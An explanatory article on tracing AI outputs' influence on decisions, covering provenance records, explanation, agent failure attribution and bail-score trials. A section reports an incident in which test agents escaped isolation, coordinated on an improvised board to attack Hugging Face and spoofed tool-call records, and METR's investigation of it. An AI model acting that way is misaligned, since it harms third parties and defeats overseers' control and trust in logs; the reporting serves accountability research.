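# Tracing AI Influence on Decisions and Deciding When to Require Explanations

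## What tracing an AI system's influence on a decision involves

Many organizations now give part of a decision to an AI system and leave the rest to a person. A bank's model scores loan applicants before a loan officer reviews them, and in some American courts a judge sees a computed risk score before setting bail. An AI output is whatever such a system passes on, whether a score, ranking, summary, recommendation or action. A downstream decision is one that comes after the output and may depend on it. Usually a person makes that decision, but another computer system can.

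It is often hard to tell afterwards how much the AI output mattered. The judge may have set bail for reasons that had nothing to do with the score. Tracing the output's influence involves asking what happened (which data, outputs and people played a part, and in what order), what difference the output made to the decision, and why the system gave that output and not another. Good records can establish what happened. What difference the output made is a causal question, so answering it requires a comparison with a decision made without the output. Why the system gave that output requires an explanation. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, though people often treat it as if it did.

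### An invented loan application

A hypothetical lender buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, and the model gives one applicant a score of 560. The lender's usual cutoff is 600, but a loan officer may approve anyone above 550, so this application goes to an officer. The officer also has a language model's summary of the applicant's file, but the summary leaves out a loan the applicant repaid. The officer refuses the application, and the refusal becomes part of the training data for next year's model.

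The lender here is the deployer, the organization that uses an AI system in its decisions, and the software firm is the developer. The decision chain is the sequence from first input to final decision and its effects. In this case it runs from the applicant's data through the scoring model, the cutoff rule, the summary and the officer to the refusal and next year's training data. The score and the summary are AI outputs. The cutoff rule is not AI, but at a score of 540 it would have left the officer no discretion to approve the application.

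### What happened

A provenance record shows where data and outputs went, when, and through which system or person. For this applicant, it would hold the file as it stood that day, the score and the version of the model that produced it, the summary, the officer's decision, and the later transfer of the refusal into the training data. Anyone who compared the file with the summary would see that the summary omitted the repaid loan.

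Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, argued for records of this kind across whole chains of connected systems, covering the inputs to a decision, its nature and its flow-on effects. They also pointed out that people usually lose sight of data once it crosses a technical or organizational boundary, which is a practical problem for a lender that gets its scores from someone else's model.

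A complete record can still leave open what caused a decision and whether the reasons behind it were good. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct which components, configurations and decisions produced a system's behavior at a given time. But a log directly shows only the order of events and how they are connected. It may show that a loan officer opened the summary and refused the loan six minutes later, but this doesn't establish that the summary led to the refusal. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, raises a related problem with the definitions in technical standards. One definition covers an element's reason for existing, but the traced record doesn't show whether that reason is a good one.

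Records also depend on the people who keep them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) cites research on how record-keeping for accountability changes organizations. In that research, most respondents who reported a change thought the change was good, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them.

### What difference the output made

An AI output's influence is the difference between what the officer decided with it and what the officer would have decided without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D(1) for the decision a person makes with an AI recommendation and D(0) for the decision in the same case without one. The recommendation changed the decision if D(1) and D(0) differ. In the loan case, D(1) is the refusal. Nobody can observe D(0), because the officer decided only once, with the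 score and the summary at hand. If the officer would have refused anyway, the score and summary had no influence, however prominent they are in the record.

Their own experiment shows how far a record could mislead on this point. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, had to choose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw a risk-assessment tool's recommendation in a random selection of cases. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where the judge saw it, and in 69.9% of the 943 cases where the judge did not. The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. An auditor with records of only the first group might think the tool very powerful. The difference is also a net figure for a group, so it does not identify the defendants whose bail decisions depended on the recommendation.

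A claim about influence also means little until whoever makes it specifies the alternative that "without it" refers to. Without the summary, the officer might have read the full file, found the repaid loan and approved the application, or might have relied on the score alone and refused it. Comparing the actual summary with a corrected one instead measures the effect of the omission.

### Why the system gave that output

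An explanation is an account of why a system gave an output or why someone reached a decision. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz et al., 2017) defines it as a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how a decision-maker reached a particular conclusion from a particular set of inputs. The paper adds that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a given input affected the result. It should therefore answer at least one of these questions: What were the main factors in the decision? Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision? Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

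Someone can know how a system produced a recommendation without knowing how it influenced the decision. The Wisconsin tool computes scores from age and criminal history, and a fixed formula combines these scores with local considerations to produce a recommendation. Anyone with the formula can work out why the tool recommended cash bail for a given defendant. Ben-Michael and colleagues still needed a randomized trial to learn how the recommendations affected the judge's decisions.

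An explanation of an output can also miss much of what happened. A correct account of the 560 would not mention the summary. A list of the factors a system used may also draw attention away from those it left out. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge credit decisions about hypothetical applicants. One decision was a mistaken refusal in which the algorithm had not used relevant facts, including an income of £280,000. Of the participants who saw all the data available to the algorithm, 51% challenged the refusal. The share was 11 percentage points lower among those who saw only the factors it had used and their importance, and 20 points lower among those who also saw the exact decision rule. More of the people in these groups felt confident that they could challenge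 a wrong decision.

The same explanations did slightly better when the error was incorrect input data, which 92% of the first group caught, as did 94% of those who saw only the factors considered. This makes sense because participants could check the data against the applicant's profile. The experiment used a simplified algorithm, so the effects may not be the same size with real lenders. Still, the repaid loan is also an omission, and readers of the summary can notice it is missing only if they already know about it.

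### The system in general and the single decision

The software firm could explain how its scoring model works without mentioning any applicant. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this to explaining how gravity works or how to bake a cake. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) uses the usual technical terms, "global" for an account of the system in general and "local" for an account of one case. The two accounts can differ. For example, a model may give income half the weight overall while credit history decides a particular application, and an applicant who hears only about the overall weights may draw the wrong conclusion about their own case.

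The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, makes a similar but not identical distinction. Its *What goes into an explanation?* separates outcome-based explanations, which cover the result of a specific decision, from process-based explanations of governance, which demonstrate that the organization designed and used its system responsibly. A lender could provide extensive process-based explanations without describing how the model computes a score.

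Even a local explanation of the score does not explain the refusal. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) shows that a factor can have a large weight in a model's prediction and no effect on the decision. Suppose a short credit history lowered the applicant's score by 30 points, more than any other factor. Without that deduction the score would have been 590, which is still below the cutoff, and the decision would still have been the officer's. The officer may have refused because of the summary instead. In *Transparency as Answerability*, Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) make the same point about recruitment, where asking why a candidate failed means asking about a process of criteria, competition and choices, not about an algorithm. If a person had a meaningful part in a decision, the ICO tells organizations to make clear how and why that person reached a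 judgment with the help of an AI output.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change, such as "With a score of 600, the application would have met the usual cutoff." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) argues that explaining an automated decision need not depend on the public understanding how algorithmic systems work, and people need very little of that understanding to follow a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation differs from a finding about influence, though the two are easy to confuse because both concern what would have happened otherwise. A counterfactual explanation normally changes facts about the applicant, whereas a measurement of influence removes the AI output.

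An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the output, and the same standard can apply to a person's account of a decision. The officer may sincerely write "insufficient credit history" in the refusal letter even though a fuller summary would have led to approval. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that people are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions after the fact.

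Justification, by contrast, consists of the reasons that make a decision right or lawful, whatever process produced it. The lender's policy permits refusals below 600, which might justify this one even if the officer decided on a whim. Górski compares this to a court, where a judgment has to set out facts, law and an argument, but nobody expects the judge to report which neurons fired. Writers disagree about how explanation and justification relate. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a part of justification, while Górski considers the way people arrive at a decision largely separate from the way they justify it. The loan case favors separating them, because "The summary left out a repaid loan, so the officer refused" could be a faithful explanation of the refusal without justifying it.

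### Who wants an explanation

The applicant wants to know whether to contest the refusal, or what to change before applying again, and the model's mathematics would not help with either. The officer needs an explanation before deciding, to judge whether to trust the 560 in this case. One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The ICO warns equally about staff who distrust a system and rely on it too little.

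In an audit, someone who did not make a system or its decisions checks them against a standard. The auditor examines many files, for instance to see whether the lender treats similar applicants alike. A court looks for evidence about who was responsible and whether the lender met its obligations. These may include a legal duty to explain, which applies only when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. In the United States, a refusal of credit is one such trigger.

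One document is unlikely to serve everyone who needs an explanation. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that regulators and auditors often require rigorous documentation, while *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) says that researchers developed explainable AI techniques mainly to help data scientists improve their models. Official definitions of explainability also differ, and *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, found none that was agreed. American regulators define it by how an AI approach turns inputs into outputs, whereas the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines it by whether the people affected can understand how the system arrived at its result.

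Transparency is a broader concept that covers openness about a system's existence, use, data, workings or results, and explanation is one part of it. A lender that tells applicants a model will score them becomes more transparent without explaining anything. Brännström and colleagues propose that a system is transparent to someone in a given role to the degree that its structure allows that person's legitimate questions to be answered. On this view, the lender's system might be transparent to an auditor with access to the logs but opaque to the applicant.

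People disagree about how much of this a deployer owes anyone. Some hold that evidence of reliability is enough, meaning test results, trials and monitoring that show how often a system is right but not why. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues partly agree, since they favor using less explainable models that perform better, under adequate safeguards. Others, including Górski, hold that a lender owes people reasons they can act on. Still others value explanations mainly as evidence for later review. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) has a similar aim and calls for records from every stage of a system's life, so that regulators, courts and the people affected can each get the account they need.

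## Recording the path from AI output to final decision

Anyone who reviews the refused loan a year later depends on what the lender and its suppliers recorded at the time. Singh and colleagues call such records decision provenance, and want them to cover a decision's inputs, its nature and the effects that follow from it. The idea comes from scientific research, where people record a dataset's origin and processing so that others can reproduce the result. A reviewer can use these records to trace the history of one piece of data, such as the file behind the 560, and to see more broadly which systems and organizations pass data to one another.

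The records can also be useful before a decision. Singh and colleagues suggest automatic checks on where incoming data came from, so that a model does not run on data from a source unlike that of its training data. For example, the lender could hold back a score when part of an applicant's file came from a new supplier.

### The loan as a provenance graph

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general format for provenance records. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains the format through entities, activities and agents. The documentation of prov, a software library for the format, formally defines all three. An entity is anything with some fixed aspects, such as an object, a computer file or an idea. An activity takes place over a period of time and acts on or uses entities. An agent "bears some form of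 responsibility" for an activity, an entity or what another agent does. People, organizations and software can all be agents, so the term is broader here than in "AI agent".

In the loan case, the entities include the file, the score, the summary, the refusal and the two models. The activities are scoring, summarizing, the officer's review and the assembly of next year's training data. The officer and the lender are agents. A complete PROV file would declare each of these first. The relations between them, with invented times, look like this:

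```
used(firm:scoring, lender:file, 2026-03-02T09:30:00)
used(firm:scoring, firm:model_v4, -)
wasGeneratedBy(firm:score_560, firm:scoring, 2026-03-02T09:30:02)

used(lender:summarizing, lender:file, -)
used(lender:summarizing, host:language_model, -)
wasGeneratedBy(lender:summary, lender:summarizing, -)

used(lender:review, firm:score_560, 2026-03-02T10:02:00)
used(lender:review, lender:summary, 2026-03-02T10:04:00)
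wasAssociatedWith(lender:review, lender:officer, lender:credit_policy)
actedOnBehalfOf(lender:officer, lender:company)
wasGeneratedBy(lender:refusal, lender:review, 2026-03-02T10:10:00)

used(lender:build_dataset, lender:refusal, -)
wasGeneratedBy(lender:training_data, lender:build_dataset, -)
```

The prefix before each colon shows who created the identifier: the lender, the software firm, or the company that hosts the language model. A dash marks an optional detail that nobody filled in. The credit policy, which contains the cutoffs, appears as the plan that the officer followed. PROV's relations point from a result back to its origins, so a reviewer can start at the refusal and work back to the file.

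The officer opened the summary at 10:04, so the lender can reasonably record that the review used it. PROV also has a relation called wasDerivedFrom, for an entity whose existence or content is at least partly due to another entity. Recording that the refusal was derived from the summary would mean claiming that the summary influenced the refusal, and a log of clicks can't support that claim.

To compare the summary with the file, a reviewer also needs both documents as they stood that morning. PROV supports this by treating each version of a document as a separate entity, linked to the document in general. Each version of a model also needs its own entity. In the graph above, "model_v4" identifies a version, but "language_model" does not.

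### What a usable record holds

Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people likely to need them. The table below shows roughly what a reasonable minimum would be for an AI output that feeds into a person's decision. The loan details are again invented.

| Item | In the loan case | What a reviewer can learn from it |
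|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4 of the scoring model; the exact release of the language model | Which system to test or rerun |
| Prompt | "Summarize this applicant's current debts and income" | Whether the instructions excluded repaid loans |
| Retrieved documents | The 14 pages of the file that a search tool passed to the language model | Whether the repayment letter ever reached the model |
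| Settings | The length limit and the degree of randomness | Whether a rerun might produce a different summary |
| Thresholds | 600 as the usual cutoff and 550 as the floor, on that date | Why a score of 560 went to an officer |
| Post-processing | A template that cuts summaries to one page | Whether the model mentioned the loan and the template removed it |
| What the person saw, and when | The score at 10:02 and the summary at 10:04; the full file stayed closed | What the officer could have known |
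| Who received the result | The applicant and the lender's data team | Where to send a correction |

Suppose the reviewer wants to know why the repaid loan is missing from the summary. The search tool may not have retrieved the repayment letter. The language model may have had the letter but left the loan out because the prompt asked for current debts. Or the model may have mentioned the loan in a sentence that the template then cut. Each fault needs a different fix, and different people are responsible for it, but the reviewer can't tell which one occurred from a log that contains only the original file and the final summary.

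*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much harder it is to trace a failure when logs are incomplete. The researchers collected 220 failed runs of AI systems that work through tasks in many steps, and had a language-model program look for the step responsible for each failure. With full records, the program found the right step in 30% of cases. With only the inputs and outputs of each step, and no description of the task, the system or its configuration, it found the right step in 23% of cases, and with outputs alone, 17%. Its accuracy at naming the right component of the system fell proportionally less, from 66% to 57% and then 54%.

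Singh and colleagues describe two ways to collect this information. In disclosed capture, programmers write into an application what it should record and when. The records are tidy but include only what the programmers thought of. In observed capture, the underlying platform, such as the operating system, logs the data that moves between applications. This misses less, but the logs can become extremely large and hard to read. The lender would probably need both methods, plus some manual entries, because neither can capture what the officer was thinking.

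### Where records break

The lender sends a file to the software firm and gets back a number. Unless the firm also reports the model version and the data it added from elsewhere, the lender can only guess at the first three lines of the graph. Norval and colleagues describe this as a general problem with buying AI as an online service, because the customer may not know how the model works or how reliable its predictions are, and warnings about bias or sampling errors can get lost as data moves along. A fault can then have effects far from its source. With even a very basic record showing that one organization sent data to a second and passed the answer to a third, investigators at least know whose systems to examine next.

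Gil and Miles illustrate PROV with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart. She traces the chart back through the company that drew it to a government dataset, and finds the employee responsible. The search works because everyone involved supplied records in a common format. PROV does not require anyone to supply records, and Singh and colleagues point out that the incentives are mixed. A record may establish who has to pay for a mistake, which is a reason to keep it vague, but it may also show that an organization did nothing wrong. A lender can require records in its contracts with suppliers, but it still has to trust that the records are accurate. How long to keep the records and who may see them are separate problems.

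Hosted models create a different gap. The lender's language model runs on another company's servers, and if that company updates the model without changing its name, the name in the lender's record no longer identifies a single system. A reviewer who reruns the prompt next year would be testing a different model without realizing it. An exact version identifier prevents this confusion, but the host may have withdrawn that version by then. The lender can store every output as it arrives, but it has no copy of the model to preserve.

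Staff can also make part of the decision outside the lender's systems, where it leaves no record. Suppose the officer photographs the file, gives it to a chatbot on a personal phone, and asks whether to approve the loan. Neither disclosed nor observed capture would register the exchange. The provenance graph would look complete, showing that the refusal came from the officer, the score and the official summary. Only the officer can report having used the chatbot. A required field for listing other tools would be easy to add, but an officer who expects to be punished for the answer has a good reason to leave the chatbot out.

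### An audit of X's recommendation code

In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an attempt to trace decisions through a large commercial system from the outside. The social network X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code that selects posts for its "For You" timeline in 2023 and a major update in 2025. The repository has about 615,000 lines. Audits of this kind are rare. A review of 176 algorithm audits found only one that had inspected source code directly, and it concerned news apps.

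The auditors used what they call a backwards walk. They started from the code that assembles the timeline and followed each decision upstream to the components and data behind it. They checked whether the live system could actually reach each component, since a repository may contain code that nothing runs. Then they graded how much an outsider could inspect:

| Class | What the release contains |
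|---|---|
| I | The logic and the values it uses |
| II | The logic, but X sets the values elsewhere |
| III | A call to an outside service or a proprietary model |
| IV | Only a name |

One of their examples is a reply by a paying subscriber, which the system scores for a user who does not follow that subscriber. The rule that excludes posts older than 48 hours is in class I. The score is much harder to trace. An external model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement, such as likes and replies, and the system computes a weighted sum of the predictions. All 30 ranking weights in the release default to 0.0, and X has not disclosed the real values, so an outsider can see how the score is calculated but can't reproduce it. Because the post is a reply from an account the user doesn't follow, the code then multiplies its score by 0.75 twice, which leaves about 56% of the original if X uses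 the defaults.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 of these dead ends, where active code depends on something missing from the release. Ten are in classes III and IV. Several involve Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam, low quality, or politically left or right. The release omits Grok's prompts and the definitions of the labels. According to a comment in the code, the political label is only used to track metrics, and the released code is consistent with this. But when a logging option is on, the system records how many posts of each leaning it showed to each user, and the auditors could not tell what X does with those counts.

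Without the check on whether code was live, 36 references to parameters that the release no longer defines would have looked like further dead ends. They are in code left over from 2023, in pipelines that X's current system does not run. A critic who relied on the old code could also attack a boost for paying subscribers that X seems to have retired. The 2023 release multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for other users. In the 2025 release those boosts are gone or unreachable, although subscription status is still an input to Navi, with unknown effect.

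X has some legitimate reasons to withhold details, since spammers could exploit its exact moderation rules. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. Even a full release would not be a provenance record, because code shows the routes a post could take through the system, and explaining why one user saw one post requires a log of what happened to it. The auditors' requests are still close to what a lender should want from its suppliers. They ask for the live parameter values, the language model's prompts and error rates, a list of the pipelines in use, and version numbers that match the running system.

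### Finding the failing step in a chain of AI agents

Suppose the lender replaces its summarizer with a team of AI agents, programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions such as searching files or running other software. One agent retrieves documents, another lists the debts, a third checks the list, and a fourth writes the summary. If the summary is wrong, someone has to find the earliest step that caused the error, which researchers call failure attribution.

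Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined the task formally. Let τ be the full sequence of steps in a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a mistake that agent i made at step t. Replace it with a correct action, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later steps to fit. Call the corrected run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

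Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts as the cause. The comparison resembles the one between a judge's decisions with and without a recommendation, except that it changes one step in a chain.

To test whether language models could do this, the researchers built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 agent systems. Three experts studied the logs and labelled the agent and step responsible for each failure. They spent about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of between 15% and 30% of their labels before they discussed the difficult cases.

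The researchers then gave the logs to a model in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step as the source of the mistake. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges to contain the mistake. In the halving method, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and repeats this until one step is left. A log of 100 steps takes about seven rounds of halving.

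These were the results for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on logs from a hand-built agent system. In this version of the test, GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| Halving | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% |

Reading the whole log at once helped the model judge the agents' roles, but the model tended to lose track of details when the log was long. On shorter logs from automatically generated systems, this method identified the correct step 12.5% of the time, compared with 19.1% for guessing. The step-by-step method was better at finding steps but used about five times as much text. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all of the methods scored close to zero.

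Those figures are now out of date. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from newer models run on the same benchmark in October 2026. On the long transcripts, which average 29 steps, Anthropic's Opus 5 identified the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. The older Opus 4.8 scored 79% and 39%. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 28 transcripts, so Opus 4.8's lead on steps is one transcript. On the short transcripts, the best result for steps was 52%, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The researchers did not test halving.

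So a current model can usually identify which agent the lender should examine, but it picks the wrong step in nearly two out of three long transcripts. A person therefore has to check its answer before the lender settles who was at fault.

The models may already have some of the missing ability. Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations instead of its answers. For Qwen 7B, a small model with public weights, both all-at-once and step-by-step prompting found none of the failing steps in the long transcripts, while a probe found 29%. This is promising, but a probe requires access to the model's internals and labelled failures for training. A lender that rents its model from another company would usually have neither.

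### The assumption of a single decisive error

Who&When has one correct answer for each failure, which is a bigger simplification than it may seem. The instructions require adjusting the later steps after correcting a mistake. If that adjustment also removes any later mistakes, correcting the first mistake in a run would nearly always lead to success, and even a harmless slip near the start could count as the cause. The experts avoided this by using their judgment to choose the more serious errors, which is sensible but means that the labels partly reflect opinions about seriousness.

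Chen and colleagues instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking into account whose job it was to catch mistakes. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent later lets it through, they attribute the failure to the checking agent, because the system could still have recovered until then.

The two rules can lead to different conclusions about the same refusal. The summary left out a loan the applicant had repaid, and the officer refused the application without opening the file. Under the rule that looks for the earliest decisive error, the summarizer caused the wrong refusal. Under the rule that Chen and colleagues use, the officer is responsible if they had a duty to compare the summary with the file. A more detailed log would not settle this, because the disagreement is about how the lender divides responsibility.

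The labels have other weaknesses. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the Who&When cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from the logs provided, which contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be defects in the test. In Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, annotators working separately reached an agreement of 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers also let their program rerun a system from a suspected step to see whether a change would have helped. This is close to the comparison in the formal definition, but it raised accuracy in identifying the step only from 30% to 33%.

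### Reconstructing an incident with hundreds of agents

The idea of a single decisive error is less useful when many agents contribute to a result. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, tried to work out who did what in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

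The reconstruction of events drew on two main sources. One was a copy of the message board, whose 1.2 million entries came to more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens (word fragments) long, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The reconstruction involved matching the messages to the agents that had written and read them.

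On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and they found the writers of only three of those. They reported that the transcripts probably covered a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They repeated the test with a new sample and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely agent. They concluded that the new set covered a little over 90% of activity on the board. A lender could test its own records the same way, by picking refusals at random and trying to trace each one back to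 its inputs.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR reconstructed these from moments when an agent saw the time, such as in a web server's response, and estimated the times in between. To check the method, METR hid known times and predicted them from neighboring ones. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the check overrepresented stretches with many known times, and the worst error was about nine hours. An error of even a few minutes could reverse the apparent order of two messages, and with it the apparent direction of influence.

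In at least 96 transcripts, agents had also spoofed tool calls, so the recorded command or result differed from the real one. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and it saw no sign of larger-scale tampering, though it could not rule it out. Spoofing is in some ways worse than a missing entry, because a reader can at least notice a gap.

Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Another difficulty was that about 5% of the agents in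 the incident had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Still, an investigation of this scope would have been impossible in the time available without AI help.

The investigators could not rerun events either. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. METR therefore could not test whether that model would have acted differently if it had received a changed message, and the definition of a decisive error requires that comparison.

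The comparison probably would not have identified one culprit anyway. One agent set up the main message board, but other agents had started a different board about five hours earlier, so the rest might well have gathered there instead. Another agent coordinated much of the work, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to it. But it was responsible for only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other coordinators took over later. Removing any one of these agents might have changed little. METR therefore explains what happened with a timeline and an account of how the agents divided up the work and reasoned about it.

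That account covers the agents' conduct over a few days in July. The agreement with OpenAI excluded how training had produced such behavior. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs, which it acknowledges could take weeks or months.

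## Measuring whether the AI output changed the decision

A person can agree with an AI system because its output persuaded them or because both reached the same answer from the same facts. In the bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it, and seeing it raised that rate by only 5.6 percentage points.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases from a newer trial of the same tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in Utah. The Utah judges were much harsher than the tool. They set cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the score and in 46.1% when they did. The published shares imply that decisions matched the recommendation in about 42% of cases without the score and 48% with it. Showing judges the score raised agreement by about six points in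 both Utah and Wisconsin, but an auditor who looked only at the level of agreement would think the tool had a strong influence in Wisconsin and a weak one in Utah.

### How the Dane County trial worked

In the experiment reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the risk scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into one group. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes provided more information.

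Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for one case, D(1) with the printout and D(0) without it. But the last digit of a case number has nothing to do with the defendant, so the two groups should contain much the same mix of cases. Let D be 1 for cash bail and 0 for release on a signature. Then the average effect of the printout is

E[D(1) − D(0)] = E[D | printout shown] − E[D | printout withheld].

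Staff calculated a recommendation for every case, including those where the judge never saw it. This allows a separate comparison for each kind of recommendation. The counts come from interim data that Ben-Michael and colleagues published, and show how often the judge set cash bail:

| Recommendation | Printout withheld | Printout shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
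| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

The judge moved toward the recommendation in both directions, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out, so the bottom row alone makes it look as if the printout had no effect. Effects on men and women may also have offset each other. The 2020 paper found little overall effect on decisions, but some signs that the printout led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky. This evidence is weak because only about a fifth of the defendants were women.

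The trial also tested the whole printout, including the criminal history, so a change in a decision may have come from the history rather than the recommendation. Separating the two effects would require a third group of cases in which the judge sees only the history. Influencing decisions also does not necessarily improve them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's rate of wrong decisions did not change.

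### How earlier cases can spoil a trial

This comparison assumes that the judge's decision in one case does not depend on which earlier cases came with a printout. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt that. A judge who gets the printout in only half of cases may ignore it to treat defendants consistently. Or the judge may learn how the tool tends to rate people and apply the same pattern to cases without a printout. Either habit would shrink the measured difference, even if the tool would strongly affect decisions once the judge saw a printout in every case.

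In Raji and Liu's model, a judge who would otherwise have decided differently follows the recommendation with probability J. In one version, J rises with exposure:

J = b + a × (share of earlier cases that came with a recommendation).

Suppose that in 30 of every 100 cases the tool recommends cash bail for someone the judge would have released, and that it never recommends release for someone the judge would have given cash bail. Let b be 0.1 and a be 0.2. If the judge sees the tool's advice in half of all cases, J is 0.2 and the advice adds 6 cash bail decisions per 100 cases where the judge sees it. If the judge sees the advice in every case, J is 0.3 and the advice adds 9. A trial that shows the advice in every other case would therefore underestimate the effect of full adoption by a third.

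A trial can also overstate the effect. A judge who can act on only so many high-risk warnings may follow a larger share of them when the trial issues half the usual number.

Raji and Liu suggest randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see the score and others never do. They simulated such changes with the Dane County data. The estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten for non-white women but hardly changed for white men. The simulated judges behave as the model assumes, so these figures show how large the distortion could be but don't establish that it occurred.

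The Dane County researchers looked for such spillovers. They kept only each defendant's first arrest and found no significant effect of earlier cases on later ones in a statistical test. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of cases but leaves the share with a printout at about half, so it can't detect a judge whose habits depend on that share. Their objection is good, but their remedy requires many judges because judges differ in severity, and they note that the Dane County trial had only one. The 5.6 points are best read as the influence of a score that a judge sees half the time.

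### Measuring influence without a trial

Many deployers won't withhold an AI output at random. The simplest alternative is to record a person's view before and after showing them the output. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians in dermatology answered exam-style questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and answered again. Of 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong, raising accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

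This design comes close to showing D(0) and D(1) for the same case. But the physicians also got a second chance to think, and no group reconsidered without the AI answer, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The order matters too. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites experiments in which people followed recommendations more when they saw them at the start than after giving a provisional view. A before-and-after test may therefore understate influence in a workplace where people see the score first.

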